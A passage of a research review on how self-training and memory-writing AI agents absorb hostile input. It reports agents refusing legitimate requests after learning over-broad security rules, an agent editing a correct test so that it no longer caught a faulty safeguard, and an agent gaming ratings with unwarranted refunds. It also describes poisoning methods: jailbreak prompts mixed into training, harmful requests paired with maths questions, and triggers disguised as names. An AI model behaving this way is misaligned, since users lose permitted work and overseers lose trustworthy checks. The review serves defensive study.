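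He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* why a majority tends to grow. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and let $\beta$ be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If training went all the way to the optimum for this reward, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

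Each round thus multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose that factor is 2, and that a model can answer a harmful request in only two ways, by refusing or by complying:

| Refusal rate | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that mostly refuses | 60% | 75% | 86% | 92% |
| Model that mostly complies | 40% | 25% | 14% | 8% |

The two models start 20 points apart and end about 85 points apart. A real update makes only part of this change, so the example shows the direction of the change but not its speed. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 maths problems one at a time, using a related reward for confidence, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three of them. On the other 22, the model became surer of the answer it already preferred.

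Taking more votes doesn't correct a wrong majority. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability $\rho < 1/2$, the right one wins a vote of $m$ samples with probability at most

$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

For $\rho = 0.4$, that is 27% with 65 votes and less than 0.01% with 501. A confident majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong, so detecting a wrong one generally takes outside information.

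The damage can be hard to see in average scores. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual maths problems. Across three models, accuracy fell on 21.6% of problems, while only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Average accuracy still rose because the models became more reliable on problems they could already solve. Once a wrong answer had become the majority answer to a problem, the right one rarely came back. Weakening updates while the majority answer was still changing cut the share of worsened problems in one Llama model from 60.2% to 28.0%.

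### Harmful prompts among the maths problems

In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone slips harmful prompts in among the maths problems. They used five assistant models, two Qwen and three Llama, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. To 83 problems from the AMC, an American competition, they added about 50 harmful prompts (60% of the number of problems), worded to get around a model's refusals.

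Each run took these prompts from one of three collections: JailbreakV-28k, WildJailbreak or Llama Artifacts. Other researchers had tuned the prompts in Llama Artifacts against the same 8B Llama model. Training lasted 250 steps with eight prompts per step, so each prompt came up about 15 times. The researchers then tried other prompts from the same collection, and a safety classifier judged the answers. The table shows the share of harmful answers before and after training:

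| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% |
| Llama-1B | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% |
| Llama-3B | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% |
| Llama-8B | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% |

In 12 of the 15 tests, the model initially gave harmful answers less than half the time. That rate then fell in 11 of the 12 tests and stayed at 1% in the other. Feeding harmful prompts to a mostly safe model therefore tended to make it safer.

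Khattar and colleagues conclude that training strengthens whichever behaviour dominates, but the table gives little support for the claim that it strengthens harmful behaviour when that dominates. Only three tests began with a model that mostly complied. After training, Qwen-1.5B complied more, Llama-8B hardly changed, and Qwen-0.5B stopped complying. Even the rise in Qwen-1.5B is uncertain, because the paper gives three different rates for it before training (76%, 78% and 82%). In a workshop version with the same title, Khattar, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) called the effect weak.

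The cause of one of the falls is also doubtful. Training on maths problems alone changed the harmful rate by at most three points in 13 of 15 tests, but it cut Llama-3B's rate on WildJailbreak from 35% to 5%. With WildJailbreak prompts in the training data, the rate fell only to 16%, so those prompts probably didn't cause the fall.

### Why refusals win votes

The program that reads the answers was built for maths. According to Khattar and colleagues, it takes the last token of each answer as the label. Refusals tend to end in the same few ways, so they count as the same answer, while compliant answers end in many different ways, which splits their votes.

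A refusal can therefore win without a majority. Suppose a model writes 64 answers, of which 17 refuse and 47 comply. If all the refusals end alike and each compliant answer ends differently, refusal wins by 17 votes to 1. Qwen-0.5B started with similar proportions on Llama Artifacts, so this could be why its harmful rate fell from 74% to 0%, though the paper doesn't analyse that case. In maths, wrong answers are at the same disadvantage when they differ from one another.

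Split votes might also explain why the rates fell so far. An average of 36% could mean that a model nearly always complies with about a third of the prompts and refuses the rest. If each vote affected only its own prompt and compliant answers counted as one group, training would make the model comply even more reliably with that third, and the average would stay near 36%. But in Qwen-1.5B it fell to 2%. Either refusals won votes on prompts where the model mostly complied, or refusing some prompts taught the model to refuse others, or both.

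The gain in safety may thus depend on how the software sorts answers. If the program had sorted them into "refused" and "complied", refusals would have lost their advantage, and Qwen-0.5B might have moved towards 100% instead of 0%. In preliminary tests, Khattar and colleagues used a blank label for answers without a number, which made some models even safer, but not consistently across models and collections.

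### The loss in mathematics

Mixing other prompts into the training data made the models worse at maths than training on maths alone. The last column shows a further experiment, in which 50 harmless instructions took the place of the harmful prompts:

| Model | Before training | Maths only | With JailbreakV-28k | With WildJailbreak | With Llama Artifacts | With harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
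| Qwen-0.5B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 10.7% | 13.0% | 13.3% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 24.0% | 37.7% | 35.0% | 32.3% | 36.0% | 33.7% |
| Llama-1B | 6.2% | 10.8% | 6.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3B | 22.0% | 31.5% | 18.1% | 20.5% | 21.7% | 16.9% |
| Llama-8B | 6.5% | 14.0% | 9.0% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 9.5% |

The comparison slightly disadvantages the mixtures. Khattar and colleagues extended the mixture runs from 250 to 350 steps so that the models would see as many maths problems as in the maths-only runs, but with 60% more prompts this would have taken 400 steps. The figures are also noisy. In the workshop version, which stopped at 250 steps, Qwen-1.5B scored lower with JailbreakV-28k (29.6%) but higher with WildJailbreak (35.5%). For Llama-8B, the paper gives the maths-only result as 14.0% in one table and 11.0% in another.

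Neither issue can explain the worst results. Each of the three Llama models ended below its starting accuracy with at least two of the harmful collections. In the training logs, the models reused stock phrases regardless of the problem. Llama-1B, for example, often wrote that a problem was a classic and that the answer was 0.

Khattar and colleagues connect the drop in accuracy to earlier findings that making a model safer can make it reason less well. This doesn't seem to explain the whole drop, because accuracy also fell with the harmless instructions, which made the models less safe. Llama-3B lost more accuracy with them than with any of the harmful collections. A likelier cause is majority voting on prompts that have no single right answer, which rewards whatever ending happens to recur.

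Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, describes how such a reward could spread from one prompt to another. Take $N$ problems with two possible answers each, and let $p_i$ be the probability of the first answer to problem $i$. With three samples per vote, the average push towards that answer is

$$F_i = p_i(1-p_i)(2p_i-1)$$

This is positive when the first answer is ahead and negative when it is behind. But all the problems share the same weights, so the log-odds $z_i$ of the first answer change at the rate

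$$\dot{z}_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F_i + \eta\lambda^2\,\overline{F}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ measures how strongly the shared weights affect each problem, and $\overline{F}$ is the average push over all problems. The first term shrinks as the number of problems grows, but the second doesn't. If the problems push in different directions, $\overline{F}$ is near zero and each keeps its own answer. If many push the same way, they can drag the rest along until the model answers everything alike. In a small model, Ding prevented this collapse by blocking the shared direction and brought it back by restoring it.

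Ding didn't study harmful prompts, but 50 prompts whose winning answers end alike seem well suited to creating such a shared push. Dataset size alone is a less likely cause, because he and colleagues found that voting stayed stable with up to 128 maths problems and collapsed with 512 or more. The mixtures here had only about 133 prompts.

### Harmless instructions, combined prompts and a simple filter

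The harmless instructions came from UltraFeedback, the dataset that supplied the benign examples for Halloran and Bhatt's rewriter. After training on them, all five models gave more harmful answers to JailbreakV-28k prompts:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 27% | 38% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 22% | 25% |
| Llama-1B | 9% | 22% |
| Llama-3B | 4% | 20% |
| Llama-8B | 1% | 3% |

Khattar and colleagues suggest that the reward made the models better at following instructions, including harmful ones. But the reward measures whether endings agree, not how well an answer follows its instruction, so it may not have improved that skill. Training could still have made the models more compliant in general, since they presumably complied with nearly all of these prompts. Antonelli and colleagues saw a similar general shift after training on examples of agreement.

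An attacker can also get harmful answers rewarded by pairing them with a question the vote can settle. Khattar and colleagues wrote prompts that combined a harmful request with a maths question and demanded answers to both. The vote depended on the maths answer, but the reward strengthened the whole response, including any harmful part. Qwen-1.5B's harmful rate on ordinary JailbreakV-28k prompts rose from 23% to nearly 35%, and its maths accuracy ended at 19.1%. Llama-8B had almost never complied with those prompts, but its harmful rate rose to 45%, and its maths accuracy fell to 3.3%.

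The attack's effect depended on which harmful requests went into the combined prompts. The large rise in Llama-8B's harmful rate came with requests from Llama Artifacts, which it already complied with 90% of the time. Requests from JailbreakV-28k, which it nearly always refused, produced only a temporary rise. This fits the idea that training strengthens an existing tendency. But Qwen-1.5B's harmful rate rose with requests from JailbreakV-28k, which it mostly refused, and not with those from Llama Artifacts.

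Khattar and colleagues also tried a simple filter that gives no reward when the winning answer isn't a number. In Qwen-0.5B, with ordinary harmful prompts from JailbreakV-28k, it prevented both the loss in maths and the gain in safety. This supports the idea that votes without a numerical answer cause the loss, though the evidence comes from only one model. The filter failed against the combined prompts in both Qwen models, because the responses to those prompts end in a number. A check on the whole response might have worked better, but they didn't test one.

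### Votes and self-edits

A training signal that a model generates itself can strengthen whichever tendency the input brings out. In these experiments, the same procedure increased refusals when the harmful prompts were presented alone and increased compliance when they were combined with a maths question. The same feedback could occur in a self-editing model, but SEAL's reward works differently.

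In SEAL, a self-edit earns a reward if it helps the updated model match reference answers about the passage, even if the model would rarely write such a self-edit. He and colleagues therefore classify SEAL's reward as external and majority voting as intrinsic. Zweiger and colleagues consider the external reward an advantage, because a model rewarded for its own consistency is limited by its current ability to judge, while SEAL learns from outside data.

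When a hostile document contains a false passage, external reference answers based on that passage reward the model for learning the falsehood, even if it would otherwise have strongly resisted. A majority reward could instead reinforce that resistance if most of the model's own answers reject the falsehood. An external reward is therefore better at correcting the model's own mistakes but protects less against mistakes in the document.

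The difference would narrow if the model wrote its own test questions and chose the reference answers by majority vote. If the passage about the Tarn kettle were in the prompt during the vote, nearly every answer would probably repeat the false claim that the Tarn halves electricity use. Without the passage, the claim might lose the vote, but only if the model already knew enough to reject it.

An operator could also use votes to choose what goes into the training data. Suppose the model writes five self-edits and the operator keeps only statements that appear in at least three. If a statement appears in each self-edit with probability $p$, independently of the others, it passes with probability

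$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

At the survival rates that Graf and colleagues measured for paraphrases, a majority vote over five self-edits would raise a false claim's chance of surviving from 65.3% in a single self-edit to 77%, and cut a nonsense trigger's from 6.7% to 0.3%. Voting would still be safer than training on all five self-edits, as SEAL does with 200 passages, because without a vote a statement has to appear in only one self-edit to reach the training data. If the self-edits for each document are nearly identical, though, voting changes almost nothing. The operator would also need a reliable way to recognise the same claim in different words.

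## Agents that write their own lessons from hostile input

Some AI agents store what they learn as written notes instead of updating their weights. They do the writing step of self-editing but not the training that follows. Researchers can read these notes and compare them with the input to see what the model added or left out.

### A defence that learned too much from one attack

Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, built SED, a system that protects an agent by writing security rules from attacks that have succeeded. It works in a loop:

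1. A search picks the stored rules that best match a new task and adds them to the agent's system prompt.
2. The agent carries out the task.
3. A language model acting as judge reads the full record and decides whether the agent did something harmful.
4. If it did, a rule writer turns the episode into one or more rules. Each states when it applies, which signs to look for and how to respond.
5. An organiser files the new rules, sometimes merging similar ones or writing a more general rule above them.

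With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, SED cut the success rate of hidden instructions in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces, from 49% to 0.42%.

Noor and Jiang attacked the defence through its fourth step. In AgentDojo's version of Slack, they hid an instruction to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and the judge correctly flagged the episode as harmful. The rule writer could then produce a rule that treated membership changes in general as unsafe, when the right lesson was to ignore those requested in untrusted content. The attacker did not write the rule and had no access to the store.

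After one such episode, the researchers froze the rules and gave a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model five legitimate requests to add or invite people. Over ten runs, it completed 18 of 50 requests, compared with 50 of 50 for an agent whose SED had been exposed only to an ordinary attack. The poisoned agent refused at least one request in every run. Its performance on unrelated tasks didn't drop, and the original hidden instruction failed in all 60 attempts, so an operator who counted only blocked attacks would have missed the refusals.

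The size of the effect is uncertain, since a second batch of ten runs completed 52% of the requests, compared with 36% in the first. The experiment also covers only one kind of permission in one simulated workplace. The effect was weaker and more variable with gpt-oss-120b as the agent, because the rule writer sometimes wrote a suitably narrow rule.

Three other models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, ignored the hidden instructions when they acted as the agent, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was also the rule writer in these experiments. A model that ignores hostile instructions can still draw too broad a lesson from an attack on another model, so testing a self-editing model for prompt injection wouldn't show how it generalises.

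Noor and Jiang also tried to get their own instructions into the stored rules. This failed because the rule writer described the attack in general terms instead of copying its text. In the main experiment, however, the rule writer added a harmful rule that was never in the input, so "laundering" doesn't quite describe what happened.

The same thing can happen without an attacker. SED's judge sometimes flagged legitimate actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel, and the rule writer then wrote rules restricting them. Le and colleagues had seen a milder form of this when they gave an agent rules that SED had learned from attacks. The agent's refusals of harmless tasks in one benchmark rose from 0% to 5.1%.

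### Testing a rule before storing it

One remedy is to show the rule writer a similar but harmless case. The idea comes from *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), whose defence stores each condition for blocking a request with a condition for allowing one that looks similar. Removing these paired conditions raised refusals of harmless agent tasks from 6.3% to 20.5%.

Noor and Jiang tried this with SED and also built an automatic check. For each proposed rule, a model writes eight legitimate requests of the kind the rule might affect. The check then looks for an exception covering requests that come from the user, and tests whether the rule would block any of the eight. If the rule is too broad, the writer gets two chances to narrow it without losing the ability to detect the original attack. The table shows the share of legitimate requests that the agents completed:

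| Agent | Poisoned, no remedy | With a harmless example | With the automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 52% | 82% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44% | 72% | 60% |

Both remedies helped, and the hidden instruction still failed every time. Neither remedy is clearly better, because they differ by only three requests out of 50 on Nemotron, and the gpt-oss figures cover only two of the five tasks.

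In the Nemotron runs with the automatic check, 15 of the 25 proposed rules were already narrow enough. The check fixed nine of the others and failed on one. Some refusals remained even when a rule contained the right exception, because the agent applied it too cautiously. An operator therefore has to test what the model does with a lesson as well as check its text.

SEAL's "implications" prompt encourages similar generalisations. Suppose the makers of the Tarn kettle publish a true account of a rival's steel kettle catching fire. The model might write "Steel kettles are a fire hazard", and training on that line could steer later users towards the Tarn. Fact-checking the document would find no error. Comparing the self-edit with the document would work better, because one fire doesn't support a claim about all steel kettles. The operator could also ask the updated copy of the model about other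 steel kettles before keeping the update.

### Wrong lessons from correct examples

In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tried to provoke such generalisations. They gave agents ten cases in which an unusual approach was right for that case, and described the disasters that followed from the usual approach. The agents then summarised the cases into a lesson. In one example, two travel bookings ended in disaster because nobody had checked the weather. The agent wrote a rule to check the forecast before making any travel arrangements, and later applied it to a flight for an indoor business meeting.

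The table shows results for GPT-4o. For maths and medicine, success means a wrong answer that the agent wouldn't otherwise have given. For tool use, it means unnecessary steps.

| Measure | Maths | Medicine | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent wrote an over-general rule | 77% | 68% | 85% |
| Attack success when the agent used its own rule | 59% | 52% | 72% |
| Attack success when it used the original cases | 47% | 34% | 65% |
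| Attack success without the disasters | 15% | 10% | 18% |

Summarising the cases made the attack more effective by 7 to 18 percentage points, but most of the effect was present without a summary. The summary here mainly strengthened a lesson the cases already suggested. The disasters mattered far more, since correct examples alone rarely misled the agent.

The set-up also favoured the attack. The agent was prompted for "the most important operational principle", which encourages a general rule, and every case it summarised came from the attacker. Mixing in ordinary cases weakened the effect. An operator of a self-editing model could similarly have it read several documents on a subject before it writes about any of them.

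Screening the text worked less well. Wang, Lou and colleagues had a language model audit the inputs and memories for special-case rules presented as general principles. The attack still succeeded on 40% of maths questions, while the success rates of four other attacks fell to 15% or less. Having several agents debate each lesson before storing it worked better, cutting the attack's success rate from 59% to 29%.

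Models also write over-general notes when nobody is trying to mislead them. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, separate two ways this can cause harm. Let $\text{sc}(H)$ be the situations in which a lesson from an interaction $H$ is justified, and $\text{sc}(m)$ the situations that the note $m$ covers. The writer has overgeneralised if the note covers a situation that the interaction doesn't justify:

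$$\text{sc}(m)\setminus \text{sc}(H)\neq\emptyset$$

The agent can also overgeneralise when it reads the note, by acting on it in a situation outside $\text{sc}(m)$. In one experiment, users told coding agents during minor chores that they didn't need to keep asking for confirmation. The agents typically wrote this down as a standing preference not to be asked to confirm any action, and 93% of the 599 notes were broader than the user's instruction.

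Comparing notes with raw transcripts helps separate the two causes. In another experiment, agents spent ten sessions updating software tests that were out of date, then encountered a correct test that exposed a faulty safeguard. In 82.3% of episodes with its own notes, Claude Sonnet 5 changed this test so that it no longer caught the fault. The rate was 0.8% with the transcripts and 3.2% with no memory. For this model, nearly all the harm came from turning the sessions into notes, although a short rule may also influence an agent more than a long transcript does. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overgeneralised from the transcripts as well as from its notes, and its rate with transcripts rose from 11.0% to 44.7%.

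In the confirmation experiment, how broad a note looked didn't consistently predict how often agents took unsafe actions, so reading the notes wouldn't have shown which were dangerous. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a different safeguard, requiring the writer to cite specific episodes for each lesson. In a self-edit, each line could cite the sentences that support it, which would make the generalization from one steel kettle to all steel kettles easier to spot.

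### What memory systems drop and keep

Other memory systems only pick out facts from a conversation and rewrite them for storage. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this removes planted text. It compared three such systems with a store that keeps everything word for word, using a personal, a medical and a financial assistant. The table shows how often the planted text reached storage. Text with a trigger counted only if both the trigger and the harmful statement survived.

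| Planted text | Word-for-word store | A-Mem | LangMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful statement alone | 100% | 87–100% | 93–100% | 97–100% |
| Statement with a trigger simply attached | 100% | 18–37% | 59–74% | 49–58% |
| Statement and trigger in one coherent sentence | 100% | 98–100% | 91–100% | 94–98% |

The systems dropped attached triggers as irrelevant, stored them separately from the harmful statement, or reworded them. Even when LangMem and Mem0 stored both the trigger and the statement, later searches never returned the statement as the top result, and the attack success rate was zero.

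The coherent version avoided these problems by making the trigger look like a name and giving it a role in the sentence. It succeeded in 77% to 95% of tests on the three systems. This fits the evidence that claims survive paraphrasing better than meaningless triggers do, and supports the earlier concern about product names as triggers.

Harmful statements without a trigger nearly always reached storage too, but the searches in these tests never returned them. SEAL has no such search between what it has learned and its answers. The storage rates are therefore a better guide than the attack success rates to what a self-edit might contain, though neither shows what the model would learn from training on the self-edit.

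Further rewriting did little against the coherent version. When another model paraphrased both the stored notes and the users' questions, the attack still succeeded in 77% to 89% of tests. Repeatedly merging old notes with new ones worked no better. As ordinary conversation continued from round 10 to round 40, attack success fell only from 96% to 92%, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 93% to 81%.

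How often malicious content is stored can depend heavily on which model writes the memories. In Hermes Agent, an open-source assistant, the main model helps decide what to store. Wang, Yang and colleagues disguised a malicious medical recommendation as the user's preference. Six models stored it in 83% to 100% of attempts, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 20%. In an earlier test, where a separate system wrote the memories and Opus only answered questions, the storage rate was 92%. The two tests used different systems, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a cautious model can filter out dangerous-looking content when it writes the memories. It would have much less reason to reject a claim that looks harmless, such as one about a kettle's electricity use.

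Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, compared five memory designs after a single hostile instruction. They added the instruction to something the agent read during its first task, then followed the agent through later ones. With GPT-5.6 Luna on 93 sequences of tasks, the results were:

| System | Main form of memory | Instruction reached memory | Later tasks where it resurfaced | Later tasks where the agent followed it |
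|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | Graph of relations | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% |
| Letta | Layered memory | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% |
| Memora | Linked facts and episodes | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% |

Only Mem0 removed many of the instructions at the writing stage, perhaps because extracting facts tends to leave out commands. The other figures in that column may overstate the problem, because they count fragments of the instruction as well as complete copies. Graphiti stored nearly all of the instructions but often failed to retrieve them. In one run, it stored the instruction's exact text, but its search returned only a list of relations that omitted it.

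SEAL's "implications" prompt is closest to Mem0's fact extraction. Like that extraction, it might keep some instructions out of the self-edit, but the original passage would still contain them.

No design was safe against an attacker who tailored the instruction to it. When Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues refined the instruction for each memory system, the agents followed it in 9% to 46% of later tasks. Existing memories offered some protection. In a test on tasks from several fields, with about 50 ordinary conversations already in memory, the agents followed the instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks.

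### Deleting a lesson

An operator who finds a bad rule in a text store can delete it or add the missing exception. Choi and colleagues also tested a way to limit the damage before anyone finds the bad entry. When attackers wrote directly into the store, the rate of wrongful refusals rose from 10.8% to as much as 32.1%. Giving unvetted entries a tenth of their normal weight in searches brought the rate back to 10.8%.

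Deleting text has limits too. Noor and Jiang never saw SED remove the over-broad rule by itself. As harmless tasks accumulated, agents completed about 60% to 65% of legitimate requests but still had trouble with requests to add several people at once. In *MemoryDojo*, the original hostile instruction resurfaced in some later tasks, and in 18% to 40% of those, at least part of it came from entries that the memory system had since written or changed. Deleting the first entry would have left those entries in place, though an operator could still search for them.

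Once a self-editing model has trained on "Steel kettles are a fire hazard", the operator can't undo the lesson by deleting or narrowing a sentence. Discarding a separate LoRA correction also removes everything else the model learned from the document. With a combined correction, the operator has to retrain from earlier weights without the bad line, which requires having kept both those weights and the self-edits. The remedies for written rules are therefore easiest to use before training, while the self-edit is still text.

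It is unknown how much harm an over-broad rule would do if a model were trained on it. SED puts its rules in the system prompt, where the agent reads them as instructions, so a fall to 36% of legitimate requests is weak evidence of what training on the same words would do. Researchers could test this directly by training one copy of a model on the broad rules from that experiment and another on the narrowed ones, then giving both copies the same five legitimate requests with no rules in the prompt.

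## Whether a planted bias carries into later rounds

After a hostile document changes a self-editing model, the altered model writes the next self-edit. Suppose a model has learned from such a document that the Tarn kettle halves electricity use, and then reads an honest passage about saving energy at home. The implications it writes for its self-edit might include "Replacing an old kettle with a Tarn saves electricity". The model would then train on the attacker's claim a second time, and an operator who checked the new passage would find nothing wrong with it.

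Whether a bias fades or grows this way depends on three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- persistence, meaning how much of the bias stays in the weights after the model trains on unrelated text
- reappearance, meaning how often the bias turns up in the text that the model writes for later training
- the effect on the next update, meaning how much bias the model gains from training on that text

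A bias can score high on one measure and low on another. For example, a backdoor might persist for hundreds of updates but never reappear because no later document contains its trigger.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) studies social bias in models trained on synthetic text. It separates persistence from reappearance by running the same loop in two ways. In one, the latest model writes new text each round, but training always restarts from the original weights, so only the text can carry a bias forward. In the other, training continues from the previous round's weights, so the weights can carry a bias too.

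The distinction matters for cleaning up after an attack. Retraining from the original weights without the hostile document's self-edit removes the bad update's effect on the weights, but the line about replacing an old kettle stays in the training data because it is in the self-edit for an honest passage.

### How often poison reappears in written data

The best evidence that a planted bias would fade comes from *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on datasets in which 2% of the examples were poisoned. They then had the model answer ordinary requests and measured the share of its answers that contained the planted content, which they call the infection rate. The planted content included an insult to Donald Trump, praise for OpenAI, a false value for the mathematical constant e, and several backdoors.

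The paper's text gives an infection rate below 0.1%, but 9 of the 21 results in its tables are above that figure. The highest is 1.10%, for the false value of e, which is still lower than the 2% in the original training data. The same model gave the false value 84% of the time when tested on it directly, so it had learned the value but rarely produced it otherwise.

The researchers' explanation is that ordinary requests are seldom about the poisoned subject. In the public datasets they examined, at most 0.24% were. They argue that an attacker couldn't overcome this by planting more poisoned data, even at 40% of the training data, because someone else chooses the requests.

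That argument is weaker for a self-editing model, because documents take the place of requests and an attacker can supply some of them. A second document about kitchen equipment, with nothing false in it, might make the model restate what it learned about the Tarn. If an operator's documents are all about household appliances, the subject would also come up far more often than in a general dataset.

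A planted belief would probably reappear more often with SEAL's "implications" prompt than with its "rewrite" prompt. The infection rate measures only visible content, so it would not capture a bias that passes through wording alone, as in subliminal learning.

### Poison that the model learns to repeat

In the ordinary attacks, the poisoned examples are separate from the good ones, so the model learns to produce the planted content only in response to similar requests. The researchers then inserted the planted sentence into good answers to unrelated requests. One answer, an itinerary for a virtual tour of Africa, had the insult to Trump in the middle. A model trained on such answers learns to insert the sentence into whatever it writes.

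For backdoors, the inserted sentence described how to respond to a particular request. The table shows the results for BadNet, the simplest of the backdoor attacks. "Attack success" is how often the poisoned model itself showed the behaviour when given the trigger.

| Planted behaviour | Attack success, ordinary | Infection rate, ordinary | Attack success, inserted | Infection rate, inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
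| Answers harmful requests | 85.9% | 0.05% | 89.9% | 64.5% |
| Responds negatively | 99.5% | 0.15% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| Refuses requests | 100% | 0.02% | 58.3% | 56.9% |

A poison that made up 2% of the training data appeared in more than half of what the model wrote. For two of the three behaviours, the attack worked less reliably on the poisoned model itself. Splitting the poison evenly between the two forms brought the success rate on that model back up, but the researchers note that this doesn't guarantee a high rate in models trained on the text it writes.

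They also repeated the cycle for five generations, training each model on text from the previous one. Attack success dropped sharply after the first generation with ordinary poisoning, but held steady and sometimes rose with inserted poison.

The infection rate somewhat overstates how much harm the text would do, because it counts every answer that contains the planted sentence, even those that go on to correct or qualify it. One answer stated that e is 3.14, then added that this is actually the value of pi. Others followed the insult to Trump with a remark about respecting different opinions. In SEAL's single-passage training, though, the false line could be separated from a correction on the next line.

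Inserted poison is also fairly easy to see. A self-edit about a bridge that suddenly praises a kettle would look odd to a reviewer, and comparing it with the passage would flag the line. An automatic search for abrupt jumps in perplexity caught 87% of sentences inserted at random, but it also wrongly flagged 14% of clean examples. It caught only 29% when the researchers chose the position more carefully and had a language model write linking sentences around the insertion.

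A single hostile document would be unlikely to produce this effect because it covers one subject, and the model has to train on the planted sentence in many unrelated contexts to learn to repeat it everywhere. An attacker who planted the same sentence in documents on dozens of subjects would be more likely to succeed.

### Whether later edits wear the bias away

Even if a bias never reappears in the training text, it could stay in the weights. The closest test on SEAL used ordinary facts. Zweiger and colleagues gave the model eight passages in a row, with a self-edit and a weight update for each. After every update, they retested the model on all the passages so far. Accuracy on earlier passages declined gradually but didn't collapse. The standard errors are mostly between 2 and 4 percentage points, so the overall trend is more trustworthy than the change after any one edit.

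If the model stores the claim about the Tarn like any other fact from a passage, it should forget the claim at a similar rate. This may not always happen, because the test passages cover different subjects, so later self-edits were unlikely to repeat an earlier fact, whereas an attacker can choose a claim that keeps coming up. A preference or a backdoor may also last for a longer or shorter time than a fact. For instance, clean instruction tuning removed most of a planted preference in one pretraining experiment but left a backdoor in place in another.

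*Layer of Truth* (2025) describes false facts that persisted after the model lost the ability to write properly. In models that kept training on poisoned data, answers about the word "estivation" broke down into repeated fragments, but the false answer stayed intact. Because the training data was still poisoned, the result provides little evidence about how long a false fact lasts after the poisoning stops. It does suggest that an operator can't assume a visibly deteriorating model has lost the planted content.

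SEAL did not reward the model for retaining earlier passages. Zweiger and colleagues suggest reducing forgetting by having the reward penalise lower scores on earlier passages, or by limiting each update to changes that don't disturb existing knowledge. Either method would probably protect a planted claim just as well as a true one. If so, continued use would be less likely to remove a planted claim from a self-editing model that forgets less.

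### Safety loss without an attacker

A model can also become less safe from round to round when nobody has planted anything. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, compared models before and after three kinds of self-training:

| Method | What the model does | Starting models | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute-Zero | Writes coding tasks and solves them | Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, base and coder versions | HarmBench, SALAD-Bench, HEx-PHI; RedCode-Gen for the coders |
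| AgentGen | Creates simulated environments and planning tasks | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Agent-SafetyBench |
| SEAgent | Sets its own computer-use tasks, based on its failures | UI-TARS-7B-DPO | RiOSWorld |

Safety declined in every model. After self-training, SEAgent carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused, and it no longer avoided phishing websites. To track the decline, Shao and colleagues ran Absolute-Zero on two 7B Qwen models for 200 steps and tested them on HarmBench every 10 steps. The share of safe answers gradually fell over the whole run.

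They found this decline even when the model's self-written data contained nothing openly harmful. A round of safety training afterwards did little to reverse it. In one 7B model, the share of safe answers rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

The drift accumulates, but each loss may not make the next one larger, since a small, constant loss at each step would produce the same downward trend. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of self-written tasks from that of training heavily on code, and ordinary fine-tuning on maths problems has weakened refusals too. A likely explanation is that the models forgot their safety training because nothing in the new data reinforced it.

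This drift helps an attacker who wants weaker refusals, without any effort on the attacker's part. It also means an experiment with a hostile document needs a control model that reads the same number of harmless documents. Otherwise researchers would blame the attack for damage that self-training does anyway.

Written memory can fail much more suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, Shao and colleagues found that an agent's safety stayed the same until round 60, then collapsed. A few rounds earlier, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it went on to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. A similar turning point might occur with weight updates, and an operator who tests only occasionally could miss it.

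### When a compromised model scores the text

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and a fixed teacher model scores every token. The training text is therefore the student's own, as in self-editing, but the training signal comes from elsewhere. For a request $x$ and the answer so far, $y_{<t}$, the score of the next token $y_t$ is

$$r_t=\log \pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

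where $\pi_T$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign. Training makes tokens with a positive score more likely and tokens with a negative score less likely.

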